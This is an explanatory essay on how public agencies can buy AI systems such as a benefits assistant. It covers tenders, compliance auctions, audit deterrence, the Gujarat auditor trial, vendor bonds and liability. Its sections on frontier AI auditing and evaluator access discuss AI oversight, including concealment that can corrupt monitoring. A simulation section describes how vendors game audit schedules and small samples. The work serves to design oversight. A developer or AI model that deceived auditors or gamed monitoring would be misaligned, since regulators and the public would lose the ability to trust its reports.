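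There is some evidence that low bidders do worse work. Lopomo and colleagues cite Francesco Decarolis, who found smaller delays and cost overruns in Italian public contracts when the award was close to random than when the lowest bid won. Using Italian data, they estimate that their own auction would have produced nontrivial savings, but they had to assume how delays and overruns count against price, and they say the estimate is not a policy recommendation. Estache, Foucart and Serebrisky (2025), in *Can Lotteries Improve Procurement Outcomes?*, argue for adding lotteries where weak institutions keep producing bad awards, but they call the empirical evidence "still modest".

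A buyer can sometimes do better than setting a single minimum price. *Optimal Procurement Design* (Zhang, 2025) shows that the buyer should ban bids only in the price ranges where concern about quality is worst, which keeps price competition where it is harmless. The paper gives custom software as an example of a product whose quality buyers discover too late. An agency might accept bids from $8m to $8.5m and from $10m up, but none in between. A vendor that would have bid $9m then has to round up to $10m and, if nobody bids lower, enter a draw with everyone else who bid $10m.

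But to find those ranges, the agency would have to know how safety varies with cost across vendors. Italy had years of records on delays and overruns, and no agency has anything like that for AI vendors. The relationship may not even run in the direction these models assume. The low-cost vendor is the better one in Che's example, because it has found a cheaper way to supply quality, but the worse one in the lottery models, because it leaves things out. If Che's picture is right, an agency that draws lots rejects its best vendor at least half the time. Until someone has the data, the agency would probably do better to work on making the promise verifiable, and keep lotteries for purchases where it can't.

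The promise doesn't have to be perfectly verifiable. In *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026), the buyer checks sellers' claims with a noisy statistical test and voids the contract if the check fails. In the $10m contract, skipping the mitigation saves the vendor $1m. If failing the test costs the vendor the whole $10m, skipping doesn't pay as long as it raises the chance of failure by at least 10 percentage points. Quite a crude test could achieve that. However, if careful vendors also fail 5% of the time by bad luck, they will want about $0.5m more to bid. An agency that already depends on the assistant may also be unwilling to void the contract.

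### A contest for the more compliant model

In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) propose a way for regulators to reward developers who exceed the minimum requirement. (This is Zora Che, not the Che of the scoring model.) The regulator must approve every model before release and rejects any that falls below a compliance threshold. It then pairs the remaining models at random and gives the developer of the more compliant model in each pair a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. The other developer can still release its model. This is an all-pay auction, because developers pay for their safety work whether or not they win a premium.

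With the threshold alone, every developer that takes part spends exactly enough to pass, as in any floor. The premium changes that. Each developer knows what the premium is worth to itself but not to the others, and its best spending is:

best spending = cost of the threshold + ∫₀ᵛ z f(z) dz

Here v is the premium's value to this developer, and f describes how those values are spread across developers. If they are spread evenly between $0 and $2m, the extra spending is v²/4, in millions of dollars. A developer that values the premium at $1m spends an extra $0.25m, because it expects to beat only half its rivals, and one that values it at $2m spends an extra $1m. The average developer spends an extra $0.33m and expects $0.67m worth of premium. Half of the expected premium therefore goes into safety work, and the other half makes taking part more attractive.

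Bornstein and colleagues report that their auction raises compliance by 20% and participation by 15% over a threshold alone. They calculated these figures from their formulas, using assumed distributions of values. They also ran 100,000 simulated contests, which confirmed that a developer loses by departing from the recommended spending. The simulations check the mathematics but provide little evidence of how real companies would behave.

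The 20% is also a rise in spending, and the rise in compliance is inferred from their assumption that more spending increases compliance. Working through their formula for evenly spread values gives about 19% more spending when the threshold costs a quarter of the largest possible value of taking part, 12% when it costs half and 10% when it costs three-quarters. The proportional gain is therefore smallest where the regulator is strictest. The threshold-only rule in the comparison pays no premium, so one would expect some improvement from the added money. A fairer comparison would spend the same money another way, for example on subsidies for meeting a higher threshold.

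The model assumes that more spending always increases compliance. Bornstein and colleagues tested this with image classifiers that guess a person's gender from a photograph. As they raised the minority group's share of the training images from 5% to 50%, a measure of unequal error rates between racial groups fell at every step, from 22.55 to 9.38. This result covers only one measure and one kind of spending, which was aimed directly at what was measured. A vendor can also spend money on raising its score without refusing fewer eligible claimants. It is therefore plausible that spending raises scores, but a public buyer needs it to reduce risk.

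The model also sets the same compliance cost for every developer. In Che's example, one vendor can produce much more quality than the other for the same money, and a large part of the tender's purpose is to find that vendor.

Another assumption is that developers and the regulator test on the same kind of data. Bornstein and colleagues defend it by pointing to standard benchmarks and to the standardised data that drug regulators collect. The assumption is doubtful for the benefits assistant. Suppose the vendor tests on neatly typed claims and finds that the assistant wrongly refuses 1% of eligible claimants, while the agency tests on scanned letters and finds 4%. If the safety floor allows at most 2%, the vendor loses despite having paid for mitigation. Vendors that expect such surprises will either overspend or stay away, which undermines the gain in participation.

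They leave this problem, and the design of the regulator's tests, to future work. One of their ideas is for developers to give the regulator their data to test on. The two sets of results would then agree, but a vendor could train on the questions. An agency might avoid both problems by publishing a sample of realistic claims and keeping the ones it scores secret.

Random pairing creates a smaller problem, because the two best models may be paired and one of them will then get no premium. Bornstein and colleagues suggest two fixes. The regulator can repeat the draw many times and pay each developer in proportion to its wins, or it can pay by rank, so that the developer in the middle gets half the premium. Paying by rank suits procurement better, where there may be only three bidders. It also makes luck matter less. If one assistant wrongly refuses 5 of 1,000 test claimants and another refuses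 8, the difference could easily be chance, and an agency shouldn't base the whole premium on it.

An agency could copy the scheme by putting every vendor that meets a minimum standard on a list of approved suppliers, then paying more, or sending more work, to those that test best. A single contract is harder, because the losers get nothing for their mitigation. Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev (2024) study that case in *Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design*. In their model, the buyer can observe quality and write it into the contract, but vendors have to pay for some of it before they bid. The best quality for the buyer falls as the number of bidders rises, because each vendor is less likely to recover what it spent. If five vendors each spend $1m on mitigation that only this agency can use, they spend $5m in total to prevent $3m of expected harm. The problem is much smaller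 when vendors can reuse the mitigation for other customers.

An agency that scores mitigation vendors have already done can test what it is paying for, but the losers' work may go to waste. If it instead scores mitigation that the winner will do later, only one vendor pays for it, but the agency can score only promises. Andreyanov and colleagues find that a compromise, cutting the field to a shortlist, doesn't help in their model. Under a fairly mild assumption, the buyer should either let everyone compete or deal with one vendor, and one vendor is better when the buyer already knows most of what it could learn about costs. An agency buying its first AI assistant knows very little about costs, so it should probably keep the tender open, and ask for a cheap test before the award and the expensive mitigation after it.

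## Audits: who chooses, who pays and how often

A vendor that wins a tender by promising mitigation can still save $1m by not doing it. The agency can't watch every vendor all year, but it can audit some of them to check whether they are doing the promised work. How vendors respond depends on how often the auditor comes, how much the auditor finds and what a vendor loses by failing. It also depends on who the auditor relies on for work, because an auditor whose next job depends on the company it is checking may prefer not to find problems.

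### How much an audit has to threaten

The economist Gary Becker gave the basic condition in a 1968 article on crime and punishment. Someone who might break a rule for gain compares the gain with the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. An audit therefore deters a vendor from skipping the mitigation if:

audit frequency × detection rate × penalty ≥ saving from skipping

Audit frequency is the share of contracts the agency audits. Among audited vendors that skipped mitigation, the detection rate is the share the audit catches with proof. Multiplying the two gives the detection probability.

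If the agency has many contracts like the $10m one, audits 20% of them and catches 80% of the audited vendors that skipped, a vendor that skips has a 16% chance of paying the penalty. The penalty therefore has to be at least $1m ÷ 0.16 = $6.25m. The table gives the smallest penalty that works for other kinds of audit.

| Share of contracts audited | Audit catches 80% | Audit catches 40% | Audit catches 10% |
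|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $6.25m | $12.5m | $50m |
| 50% | $2.5m | $5m | $20m |
| 100% | $1.25m | $2.5m | $10m |

An auditor who only reads the policy on human review can't tell Vendor A from Vendor B, since both filed the same policy, and so belongs in the last column at best. Even if that auditor checked every contract, the agency would still need a penalty equal to the whole price. The agency would do better to audit a fifth of its contracts with someone who tests the reviewers on planted errors, as Vendor B does.

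Auditors also fail careful vendors by mistake. If that happens in 5% of audits of careful vendors, mitigating lowers a vendor's chance of failing an audit by only 75 percentage points, and the necessary penalty rises to about $6.67m. A careful vendor would bid about $67,000 more to cover the risk of being penalized by mistake.

Auditing only some contracts saves money. In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend analysed contracts in which one side knows the result and the other can pay to verify it. If the checker has to decide in advance which reports it will always verify, the best arrangement is to verify the bad results and accept the good ones. Ten years later, Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed that checking at random generally does better, because the prospect of an audit can be enough to keep people honest. Suppose an audit costs $120,000, with $90,000 for 3,000 test claims at $30 each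 and $30,000 for studying how the reviewers work. Auditing a random fifth of contracts cuts the average cost to $24,000 per contract, but the agency then needs a penalty five times as large to deter cheating equally well.

### If the agency can skip the audit

This arithmetic assumes that the agency audits a fifth of its contracts. An agency that believes its vendors are behaving will be tempted to skip audits and save the $120,000. In the late 1980s, the political scientist George Tsebelis studied this problem as a game in which potential offenders and the police both choose what to do, which economists call an inspection game.

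Suppose that catching a vendor in time makes it do the mitigation, which is worth $3m to the public. Auditing a vendor that skipped is then worth 0.8 × $3m = $2.4m on average, and each audit costs $120,000. If 10% of vendors skip, an average audit is worth $240,000, so the agency will audit everyone. If 2% skip, it is worth $48,000, so the agency will audit no one, which gives every vendor a reason to skip. The outcome is stable only when 5% of vendors skip, because an average audit is then worth what it costs. The agency audits just often enough to make vendors indifferent between mitigating and skipping, which is 20% of the time with a penalty of $6.25m.

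If the government doubles the penalty to $12.5m, the agency can audit only 10% of contracts and still keep vendors indifferent between doing the mitigation and skipping it, so it audits less. The share of vendors that skip mitigation stays at 5%, because it depends on what an audit costs the agency and what the agency gains from it.

In this game, cutting the price of an audit to $60,000 would reduce the share of vendors that skip to 2.5%. As in the lock-in model, the agency's own stake matters even more. An agency that counts only a tenth of the $3m benefit would tolerate half of vendors skipping.

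The odd result disappears if the agency can commit to its audits in advance. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models an agency that checks what people report about themselves, such as the assets that applicants declare for Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit with a $2,000 asset limit. The agency announces how often it will audit each kind of report, and the model assumes that applicants then settle on whichever stable pattern of misreporting is worst for the agency. Even then, a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never leaves the agency worse off. Under the paper's assumptions, the agency also gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates after seeing the reports.

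Their applicants are individuals, not AI vendors, but the point about commitment should carry over. A government could write the audit rate into law, or give the job to a separate office with its own budget and require it to publish how many audits it completes. New York City did roughly the opposite with its hiring law by waiting for complaints.

### What happened in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a certified auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state's pollution control board. No firm may audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that files false reports can lose its certificate. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on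 average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably did not take all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took all 473 plants subject to the audit rules in two regions and randomly assigned about half to new rules for two years.

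Under those rules, the researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges that never audited these plants made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, measured by how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

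The researchers also repeated some readings at plants that still chose their own auditors, to see how honest the old system was. There, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance with the legal limit. Auditors tended to report numbers just below it. For particulates, a kind of air pollution, they reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the repeat tests. They reported 7% of plants above the limit, compared with 59% in the repeat tests.

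The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the change can't be due to better auditors volunteering. Some false reporting continued, and auditors under the new rules still put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat tests.

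Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average readings at plants under the new rules were 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary) lower than at the other plants. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts this difference roughly in half, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because of how the board set penalties. It ordered or threatened a shutdown in less than 10% of cases for plants with readings up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit. Honest audits made detection more likely for every plant, but plants slightly over the limit still had little to fear. An agency that audits its vendors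 well but forgives small failures should expect the same pattern.

The researchers applied the new rules as one package and had too few plants to test the parts separately, so nobody can say how much each part contributed. They argue that some parts would fail alone. Without repeat tests, for example, a plant could bribe its randomly assigned auditor, and without random assignment, an auditor known for leniency would still attract clients. Accuracy pay may have helped, because reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants just as that pay began, but the researchers hadn't randomised that change.

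The accuracy pay probably wasn't enough by itself to make auditors report truthfully. Taking samples cost an auditor an estimated 26,000 rupees more per plant than skipping them, and the gap between the best and worst pay was only 17,500. Auditors may have told the truth partly because they feared losing their certificates or future assignments.

The same project also tested whether inspecting plants more often would help. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the project's funder, gives preliminary results for plants that received about four government inspections a year instead of two. Inspectors cited those plants for more violations, but their pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The researchers think inspections had a weak effect because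 several steps still lay between an inspection and any punishment.

They estimate that the new audit system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air, but they call these numbers far from definitive. The trial lasted only two years, and in a longer scheme the people repeating the tests might start colluding with the auditors.

### What to pay an auditor for

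A simpler fix could be for the government to pay auditors for each violation they find. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how this can fail. It studies a proposed "regulatory market", in which AI companies must hire a private regulator licensed by the government. A good regulator invests in tools and staff and catches unsafe companies 60% of the time, while a poor one catches none. It costs a regulator 1 unit more to be good than to be poor. Companies can see which kind of regulator they have before deciding how careful to be.

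With a bounty, the government pays a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. Bova and colleagues compare this with "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays the regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour. The table shows the regulator's profit when the payment is 1.2 units.

| How companies behave | Bounty, good regulator | Bounty, poor regulator | Vigilant, good regulator | Vigilant, poor regulator |
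|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the regulator is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

A regulator makes a difference only in the top row. If regulators earn a bounty for catching companies that cut corners, a good regulator deters the companies and so earns nothing. It then stops investing, and the companies go back to cutting corners. Under vigilant incentives, a good regulator is paid because nothing has gone wrong, while a poor one loses its pay.

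The other rows are less encouraging. If companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does, neither scheme makes a good regulator profitable at this payment. If companies are always safe, the poor regulator earns more, so regulators grow complacent. In the simulations, where regulators and companies copy their most successful peers, vigilant incentives made good regulators common, but some poor ones remained. The paper also warns that very generous payments lead to too much regulation of harmless systems.

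Vigilant incentives need someone who can discover what the regulator missed. The engineering colleges did this in Gujarat. In the benefits case, the agency can do it by having its own caseworkers decide a random sample of refusals again each month. If they find many wrongful refusals at a vendor that has just passed its audit, the auditor should have to explain why the vendor passed.

Becker's condition also applies to the auditor. Suppose an auditor can save $100,000 of the $120,000 fee by only reading the policy. If the agency repeats one audit in five and catches 80% of the sham audits it repeats, the auditor must lose $625,000 when caught to remove the expected gain from cheating. Refusing to pay the fee takes away only $120,000. Removing the auditor from the list of approved firms could take away the remaining $505,000 in about two and a half years if it makes $20,000 on each of ten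 audits a year. Repeating half the audits would lower the necessary loss to $250,000.

### Vendors that know when the audit is coming

An AI contract lasts for years, so the vendor reports its results many times, and an honest auditor may check only some of the reports. Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated this in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* and updated the simulation in July 2026. In the simulation, a company reports a figure in each of 12 rounds. In audited rounds, the auditor compares the reported figure with the true one and flags a gap only if it is too large to be due to chance.

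A company that knows the audit schedule can easily avoid being caught. In one version, the auditor checks 4 of the 12 rounds. The company reports honestly in those 4 and adds 5 percentage points to its reported figures in the other 8, so the auditor never finds a false report.

The remedy is to choose the audited rounds at random and keep them secret. In all 30 simulated runs, this caught a company that added 5 points in every round, and also one that guessed which 4 of the 12 rounds would be checked and lied in the rest. The guessing company escapes only if it gets all 4 rounds right, and there are 495 possible combinations. Secrecy works less well against a company that lies rarely. One that misreports in a single round, perhaps the month when its assistant was failing badly, escapes two times out of three, and one that misreports in three rounds escapes about a quarter of the time.

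The other evasion uses small samples. The auditor in the simulation flags a gap only if:

|reported figure − true figure| > 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

p is the reported figure and n is the number of cases behind it. The right-hand side is the margin that chance could explain, which grows as n shrinks. Suppose the vendor reports that its reviewers catch 55% of the assistant's mistakes when they really catch 50%. With 1,000 cases, the margin is about 3 points, so the auditor flags the 5-point gap. With 100 cases, the margin is nearly 10 points, so the vendor passes every audit, no matter how often the auditor checks.

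Burnat and Davidson therefore propose a minimum sample size. In their tests, a minimum of 500 cases caught the small-sample trick at the first audit. This rule would also flag a vendor that really does have few cases, such as one reporting on seasonal workers, but the agency could let such a vendor pool several months of claims.

Another version of the auditor checked every later round once it had seen a suspicious gap. Against a company that always exaggerated, this halved the misreporting that went unchecked. But a company that knew the starting schedule reported honestly in the rounds due for audit, so the extra audits never began.

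Honest vendors can also fail an audit by chance. If each audit has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over four audits is about 19%, which matters if a flag leads to a $6.25m penalty. A stricter threshold lowers that chance to about 5%. In the simulation, it also increased the average time to detect a company that picked the most flattering of several defensible measures from 2.7 rounds to 4.2.

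The simulation has no payoffs, so it can't show how tempting any of these tricks would be, and the paper makes no claim about how common they are. The simulation also assumes that the auditor knows the true figure, but in the benefits case the auditor has to establish it by deciding claims again.

### Auditing the company behind the model

An agency can audit the benefits assistant, but it can't easily audit the company that trained the underlying model. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and 40-odd colleagues, describes how specialists might do this on everyone's behalf. They would use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims, and would look at the whole company, not just one model.

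This wide scope matters to a government buyer because developers sometimes make a version for a particular customer with different safeguards. An audit of the best-known product could be accurate but give the agency little information about the version it is buying. Under the proposal, audit findings would also expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, for example if the developer changes a filter or gives the model a new tool.

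The proposal defines four levels of assurance. The higher levels need more access and leave less room for a company to deceive the auditor.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | Rough cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal information | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months | Internal safety documents, staff interviews, samples of logs | $1m or more | Problems in areas not sampled, long-running concealment |
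| 3 | Years | Every model, and any process or decision the auditor asks about | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous | All of this plus tamper-evident records and short-notice site visits | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods nobody has thought of |

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It says the top two levels aren't feasible yet. A level 2 audit would use up at least half of the $2m left over in the benefits example, so a single agency shouldn't buy one on its own. The cost to each customer is small if the developer's many customers share it. The paper suggests that governments require such audits in procurement, with stronger requirements for high-stakes uses such as health and defence.

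The paper's rules on independence are sensible. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, use standard terms so that companies can't shop for a friendly firm, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. But only at level 3 would someone other than the audited company have to pay the auditor. At the levels available now, the company can still pay, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The paper calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation.

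Readers of today's AI evaluations usually can't tell how independent the evaluators were. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, some by developers and some by outsiders, from 0 to 2 on how fully they explained different aspects of the evaluation. The average score for explaining how the evaluators were chosen and paid was 0.15, with three reports scoring 1 and the rest 0. Like the scores for vendors' FactSheets, these measure only what was disclosed.

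### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators gained much better access during 2026. In June, the nonprofit evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR a version without the usual safeguards and let it read the model's raw reasoning, but METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post.

For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic shared five confidential passages missing from the public version of its risk report and answered more than two dozen questions. METR also ran a pilot with four developers in February and March. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That statement lets readers judge how much they are missing, and an agency should ask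 for a similar one in any audit it relies on.

In October, Anthropic gave six staff from the outside evaluator METR laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

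Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that OpenAI had promised a similar approach, and that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations. OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a lot to a buyer, because a warning is much less useful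 after the agency has signed.

The published terms improve on the June arrangement, in which OpenAI had to approve the whole post, but they still leave out much of Gujarat's audit system. The table compares that system with METR's position at Anthropic, the strongest of the new arrangements.

| | Gujarat's new audit rules | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The researchers, by lot | Anthropic |
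| Who paid? | A central pool, at a flat rate | Nobody pays METR a fee, and Anthropic supplies the access and equipment |
| Who checked the auditor? | Engineering colleges, on 20% of readings | No second team in the reported terms |
| What did accuracy earn? | Up to 50% more than the lowest rate | Reputation |
| Who could punish the company? | The state's pollution regulator | Nobody directly |

METR comes closest to meeting the condition on pay. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no compensation for these assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR therefore earns no fee for a favorable report, but it needs the access to do its work, and Anthropic could presumably decline to renew it. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself lists economic and operational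 independence among its four conditions for evaluators, along with expertise, sufficient access and freedom to publish.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their appointment, because a bank doesn't pick its examiners. Reuters reports that experts have raised this concern about Anthropic and OpenAI, and that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

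None of this suggests that METR is shading its findings. Its reputation for independent work may keep it honest without Gujarat's rules. Reputation would be a less reliable safeguard if dozens of commercial firms competed for this business, as audit firms did in Gujarat, and governments that require audits will create that market.

### What a government could add

A government could supply most of the missing conditions for the systems it buys. Agencies could pay into a central pool, and a separate office could draw auditors by lot from an accredited list, pay them a flat fee, and have one audit in five repeated. If the office audited 20 of 100 contracts worth $10m each, at $120,000 per audit, the audits would cost $2.4m, and repeating four of them would add $480,000. Spread across all 100 contracts, that is about $29,000 each, or 0.3% of the price. For $1m contracts, the share would be about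 3%, so agencies might audit those less thoroughly.

Assigning auditors by lot works only if enough competent auditors are on the list. Few firms can yet judge an AI system well, and a lottery among three of them, two of which also sell consulting to the vendor, would add little independence. Duflo and colleagues note that where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, assignments should last longer than a year. The office could draw a new auditor every three years and bar each one from selling anything else to the vendor during its term.

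An audit of the benefits assistant is easier to repeat than an audit of factory smoke was. Emissions change from day to day, so two honest readings can differ, while a claimant's file stays the same and a second auditor can decide the same case. A second team can also rerun the tests behind a developer's claim that its model won't pursue aims of its own, but two competent teams may still disagree about what the results mean. The office would then have trouble proving that the first auditor had been careless, and without that proof it has no good basis for withholding a fee.

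## Bonds, liability and other money a vendor can lose after a failure

An audit deters a vendor only if the vendor can pay the penalty for failing it. The simplest way to ensure this is to collect the money before the work starts. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, applied this idea to police officers and other officials who might take bribes. In their scheme, each recruit pays an entrance fee as large as the temptation to cheat, earns a salary supplement roughly equal to the interest on it, and gets the fee back as a pension unless caught taking bribes.

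### How a bond works

A vendor can back its contract with a bond, in which a surety, usually an insurance company, promises to pay the government if the vendor fails to do what it owes. The Department of Energy's *Part 28* (2025), a version of the US federal rules on bonds, says the bond must state the most the surety can have to pay. The vendor can instead pledge Treasury securities, a cashier's check or a bank's letter of credit. Unlike an ordinary insurer, a surety that pays normally recovers the money from the vendor, so the vendor still bears the loss unless it has gone bankrupt.

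For the benefits assistant, the trigger could be a wrongful refusal rate above an agreed limit in the agency's monthly re-check. An independent panel would confirm the finding, and either side could appeal. The bond has to outlast the contract, because some wrongful refusals are discovered only when a claimant appeals months later. The agency might return half of the bond when the contract ends and the rest after another year.

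The contract also has to define whose losses count. An ordinary bond covers the government's own losses. Most of the harm from a wrongful refusal falls on the claimant, so under standard wording the agency might recover only its own cost of correcting the decisions.

### How large the bond has to be

Mitigation cuts the chance of a serious failure by 15 percentage points, so, as with the penalty in the lock-in model, it pays the vendor only if:

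15% × share of failures traced to the vendor × forfeit ≥ $1m

If the panel can trace every failure to the vendor, the forfeit has to be at least $6.67m. If it can trace only half of them, because the agency's own records or caseworkers might be to blame for the rest, the minimum doubles to $13.3m, which is more than the contract price.

The next table adds the cost of providing the bond, assuming that the contract lasts three years, the vendor could earn 10% a year on its cash elsewhere, and a surety would charge 2% of the bond a year.

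| Failures traced to the vendor | Smallest forfeit that works | Cost of locking up cash | Surety's fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $6.67m | $2m | $0.4m |
| Half | $13.3m | $4m | $0.8m |
| A quarter | $26.7m | $8m | $1.6m |

The example leaves $2m for everything besides the mitigation, so a cash bond uses up all of it even in the best case. A surety's guarantee is much cheaper, but sureties prefer firms that could pay them back, so a small vendor may have to pay a higher fee or pledge the cash anyway.

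A careful vendor also has a 5% chance of failing, so in every row it expects to forfeit about $0.33m and will raise its bid by that much. On average, this money comes back to the agency or the claimants.

The size of the forfeit depends heavily on the estimate of how much the mitigation helps. If the mitigation actually cuts the chance of failure by 5 percentage points instead of 15, the smallest forfeit that works is $20m.

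Dickens, Katz and Lang (1986), in *Are Efficiency Wages Efficient?*, derive a similar rule for workers, whose bond must equal the gain from shirking divided by the chance of detection. Because supervision costs an employer money and a larger bond doesn't, the rule implies that employers should demand huge bonds and supervise very little. But employers hire many supervisors and auditors, so the economists conclude that something must limit the size of bonds. The limits they suggest also apply to vendors, which may not have the money for a large bond and may not trust whoever holds it.

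### Vendors that can't pay

The size of a court award or contractual fine has to satisfy the same calculation as a bond, but the vendor pays only after the failure, if it can pay at all. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one. Lawyers call someone who can't pay the full amount judgment-proof.

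Suppose the benefits vendor is liable for the full $20m. If it has only $4m in assets, mitigation reduces its expected loss by 15% of $4m, or $0.6m, so it will not spend $1m on mitigation. A vendor with $8m reduces its expected loss by $1.2m and will do the work, even though it couldn't pay half the damage. The vendor therefore needs about $6.67m in assets that it can't protect, rather than the full $20m, to have the right incentive. A large company can avoid this incentive by bidding through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing.

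Shavell also compares strict liability, where the vendor pays whenever its system causes harm, with negligence, where it pays only if it took too little care. Negligence gives the stronger incentive, because a careful vendor escapes liability. In the example, skipping the mitigation then costs the vendor 20% of its assets in expectation, while a vendor that does it faces no liability, so assets of $5m are enough to make the mitigation worthwhile. But the court has to decide whether the vendor took proper care, and a vendor may persuade it with a signed policy on human review.

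It also matters which firm is fined. In simple models, fining the firm in charge has the same effect as fining its subcontractor, because the two adjust their contract to share the cost. Pommey (2026) shows that this fails when some of the firms can't pay. An agency should therefore hold the main vendor responsible for human review, even if the vendor has subcontracted the work to a staffing company with few assets.

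A bond removes doubt about payment but keeps out vendors that can't raise the money. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that the minimum assets a firm is required to have should be less than the harm it might cause. A firm with assets just short of the harm already has nearly the right incentives, so excluding it gains little. An agency that demanded a $20m bond to match a $20m harm would therefore exclude some good vendors unnecessarily.

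Even the smaller bond is impractical for many contracts. The median contract price in the state data is about $1m, so a $6.67m bond would be nearly seven times what the vendor earns. For such contracts, an agency would have to buy the mitigation as a separate service, share it with other agencies, or decide not to use the system for decisions that can cause $20m of harm.

### An agency that profits from a failure

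If the agency keeps the forfeited money, it gains $6.67m by declaring that the assistant has failed. Vendors that fear this will bid higher or not bid at all. Giving the money to someone else seems to solve the problem. Baseball teams do something similar when they fine players and donate the proceeds to charity.

Dickens, Katz and colleagues argue in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (1989) that paying forfeited bonds to a third party doesn't remove the temptation to abuse them. An employer that can send a worker's bond to the Red Cross can still threaten to do so unless the worker accepts lower pay. A benefits agency could similarly threaten a vendor's bond to get extra features for free. Paying a third party therefore helps only if someone other than the agency decides whether the vendor failed.

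*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a bond for AI agents that deals with both problems. The deployer puts the bond in escrow before each period of operation, and afterwards a verifier reports on how the agent ran and whether anyone was harmed. Hardware can show facts such as which model ran and how much computing it used. Establishing harm needs an audit or something like a court, so the deployer can challenge a finding of harm and appeal to a slower, more trusted process. If the finding stands, the bond goes to the people harmed.

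In return, the deployer's liability can't exceed the bond as long as the agent stays within its approved limits. In the benefits example, this cap wouldn't weaken the vendor's incentive if the bond were at least $6.67m. With a $5m bond, mitigation would reduce the vendor's expected loss by only $0.75m, and the cap would prevent courts from making up the shortfall by imposing more liability.

The proposal only partly fits a benefits agency. Compensation would go only to people who formally backed stopping the agent before the harm occurred, so a claimant who never heard of that process would get nothing. Chandra and colleagues themselves rate public service delivery as a medium fit because the harm is only partly reversible and only partly verifiable. They exclude catastrophic harm.

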